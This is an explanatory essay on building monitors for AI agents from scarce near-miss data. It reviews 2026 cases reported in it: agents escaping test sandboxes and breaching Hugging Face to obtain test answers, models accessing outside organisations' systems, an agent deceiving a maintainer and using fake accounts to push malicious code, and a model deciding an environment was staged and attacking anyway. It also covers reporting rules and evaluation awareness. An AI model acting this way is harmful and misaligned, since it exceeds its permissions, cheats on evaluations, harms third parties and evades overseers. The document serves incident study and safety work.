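No severe accidents caused by AI agents are known, whereas the auditor of a road or workplace monitor may be able to collect 30. In 2026, agents left their test environments several times and broke into other organisations' systems, but nobody has reported a death or comparable loss as a result. Builders of monitors for AI agents therefore have to rely on near misses and cases of lesser harm.

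### Which events count as near misses

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) proposes defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

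A near miss is therefore a hazard under these definitions, but so is a test environment with an unnoticed internet connection, even if no agent has ever used the connection. A list of hazards would mix near misses with much earlier precursors, as many workplace logs do.

Researchers differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the word only for events that cause harm. A builder who combined two databases would first have to check each one's definition of an incident.

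### The events of 2026

The best-known event was a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and intended the agents to have no internet access. They reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, most of the agents' attempts failed, but they gained administrative access to internal systems and opened five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or software.

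This was an incident rather than a near miss, because an uninvolved company suffered a real intrusion. The OECD's online monitor also classifies it as an incident, but the AI-generated label in its entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), gives the reason as disruption of critical infrastructure, a category that hardly fits a website that hosts AI models.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, summarises the results. In six runs, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. In one incident, software that a model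 had put online ran on 15 computers belonging to people outside the test. These incidents also caused harm, though it was apparently slight.

The clearest near miss comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the volunteer maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents hadn't escaped. Its investigation found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

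Even this event has conflicting labels. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists software developers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed, so anyone who used that label to build a monitor would classify this near miss as an accident.

### How many near misses there were

The number of near misses by AI agents depends heavily on the unit counted. Road researchers can usually agree on what to count, because a car either nearly hits a pedestrian or doesn't. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from a single breach and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. AISI's 19 actions came from ten runs, and most belonged to one sustained effort. Any ratio of near misses to accidents, like Heinrich's 300 to 1, would vary greatly depending on whether the researcher counted actions, runs or episodes.

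The choice also affects validation. If a builder split the 17,600 actions at random between a training set and a test set, both sets would contain pieces of the same breach, and a monitor could do well on the test without being able to recognise any other breach. Keeping each episode entirely in one set is safer, but it leaves very few episodes to test on.

Separate runs may not be independent either. In AISI's exercise, nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. But one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Without them, some of the nine runs might have had no unsanctioned actions, so the percentages are weaker evidence of a difference between the models than they appear.

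Several companies can also disclose the same event. The security-testing firm Irregular ran the test environments behind Anthropic's disclosure, a similar one by Meta and one of OpenAI's, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces these disclosures to a single test scenario. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that the firm declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients.

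### What companies have to report

Most of these events became public without a law requiring it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, and one of those requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the event demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

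Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face breach might not qualify, and California officials agreed. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office told the site that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a reasonable aim, but if a completed break-in doesn't meet the threshold, almost no near miss will.

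GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, argues that current rules don't reliably lead companies to report such events, independent investigators to examine them, or the industry to learn from them. OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the breach, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

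Some of Kara's recommendations would raise *R*, the recording probability. Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use, and a trial of legal protection would encourage companies to report early and candidly. Other recommendations would make each record more useful by specifying what data developers must preserve, making it easier to identify whose agent was responsible, and requiring independent investigations of serious near misses. Developers would also have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they had done so.

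A duty to report every near miss could produce more reports than an agency could read. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A possible model is the short list of serious events that American mines must report even if nobody was hurt. A similar list for agents might include any unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not anyone could show damage.

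### Agents outside the frontier companies

Even a stricter law of this kind would cover only the frontier companies, which develop the most capable models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises a memo the two wrote about New York's law for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. The law defines frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works would be better criteria. A small model that can make payments, for example, may be more dangerous than a large one that can only answer questions.

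Their other main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model can't see what the copies do and so has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend to everyone in the supply chain who builds or operates an agent. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They also want reporting to be less burdensome, because New York's law gives some companies a reason not to report.

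Builders of monitors are familiar with this problem, in which one kind of event is missing from every source. They may learn little from near misses in frontier companies' tests about a small firm's agent that runs on a downloaded model and handles invoices.

### Known events are mostly disclosed events

Hugging Face detected its own breach and disclosed it five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Anthropic and AISI each published findings from their own tests. The research group Epoch AI was a target in October 2026 and disclosed it voluntarily. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes three events, involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which agents in a safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data, so these were near misses for Epoch AI. A target with weaker security might not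 have noticed the attempts.

The known events are therefore mostly those that a company, a victim or an evaluator noticed and chose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, catalogues 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, two from companies that shared them anonymously, and 24 from public documents, 21 of them published by Anthropic and three by OpenAI. Anthropic may simply publish more, so the public cases don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

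Outside researchers provide a partial check by looking for traces that agents leave on public websites. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists several such finds from September and October 2026, but for some of them, the model and its operator are unknown. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had targeted the Australian government and others. It couldn't rule out from public data alone that the agents had accessed sensitive information, so someone building a monitor can't tell whether such cases were near misses or accidents.

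Accounts of disclosed events can have gaps too. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents' behaviour, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days in June and July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Their account therefore leaves out most of the organisational causes. Near-miss reports on British railways under-represented organisational causes, such as poor procedures and training, more than any other kind.

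AI companies could have better records than factories in one respect, because they can save test runs and search them later for near misses, as Anthropic did. A warehouse can't go back and film last year's close calls. For events inside a company, *R* depends mainly on whether the company keeps its records, searches them and publishes what it finds.

### How far the industrial analogy holds

The 2026 events are too few to test whether agents' near misses share causes with severe accidents, so arguments for and against shared causes have to rely on reasoning.

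One reason shared causes seem more likely for agents than for people is that thousands of copies of the same model may be running at once, and a tendency in one copy exists in all of them. One train driver falling asleep is only indirect evidence about other drivers, whereas an agent's near miss is more like the discovery of a design fault in a type of aircraft. However, the copies work with different instructions, tools and safeguards. AISI notes that the models it tested aren't commercially available in the configurations it used.

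Copies of an agent can also act together. According to Mission Local, around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A single agent's near misses might not resemble an accident that many agents cause together.

The disagreement over broad and narrow causes has also returned. IST finds that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI events all involved some disabled safeguards, no real-time monitoring and some route to the internet. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sees materially different control failures and warns that treating them as one would lead to the wrong remedy. Both can be right, since they describe the events at different levels of detail. But IST's conditions can't explain much by themselves, because they were presumably also present in most of the 112 AISI runs in which nothing went wrong.

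The recorded cause of an incident can also change. Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that the company later added two alignment problems to its diagnosis, one of them a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. Someone labelling the incidents in July would therefore have recorded different causes from someone labelling them a month later.

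The age of the data is a bigger problem for agents than for drivers. Japanese researchers could combine taxi videos from 2006 to 2015 because the way people brake has changed little. AI companies replace their models within months, and a new model may get past something that stopped the old one. IST reports that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in their test environment and given up. An estimate of *E*, the escalation probability, based on those attempts would have been too low. AISI concedes that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. Near misses caused by a badly configured environment should stay relevant for longer, since the next model may run in the same environment.

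Staging events is the usual remedy for scarce data. It works better for forklifts, which behave the same way in a drill as in a real emergency, than for AI agents, which may suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The cause may be better training, or the models may have recognised that they were being evaluated. In the second case, staged tests would make agents look safer than they are.

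Suspecting a test can also make an agent more willing to act dangerously. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude reasoned that its next step would be a real attack and was "not okay", but then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead. Staged tests might therefore contain too many dangerous acts or too few, and a builder who doesn't know which can't correct the error by weighting the data.

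Replaying a real event avoids this difficulty because the agent has already acted. But a monitor that raised an alarm during a replay of the Hugging Face breach would have passed a test on one famous event that its builders had probably studied. The result would not show how often the monitor would raise false alarms in ordinary work, or whether it would catch a severe accident that began differently.
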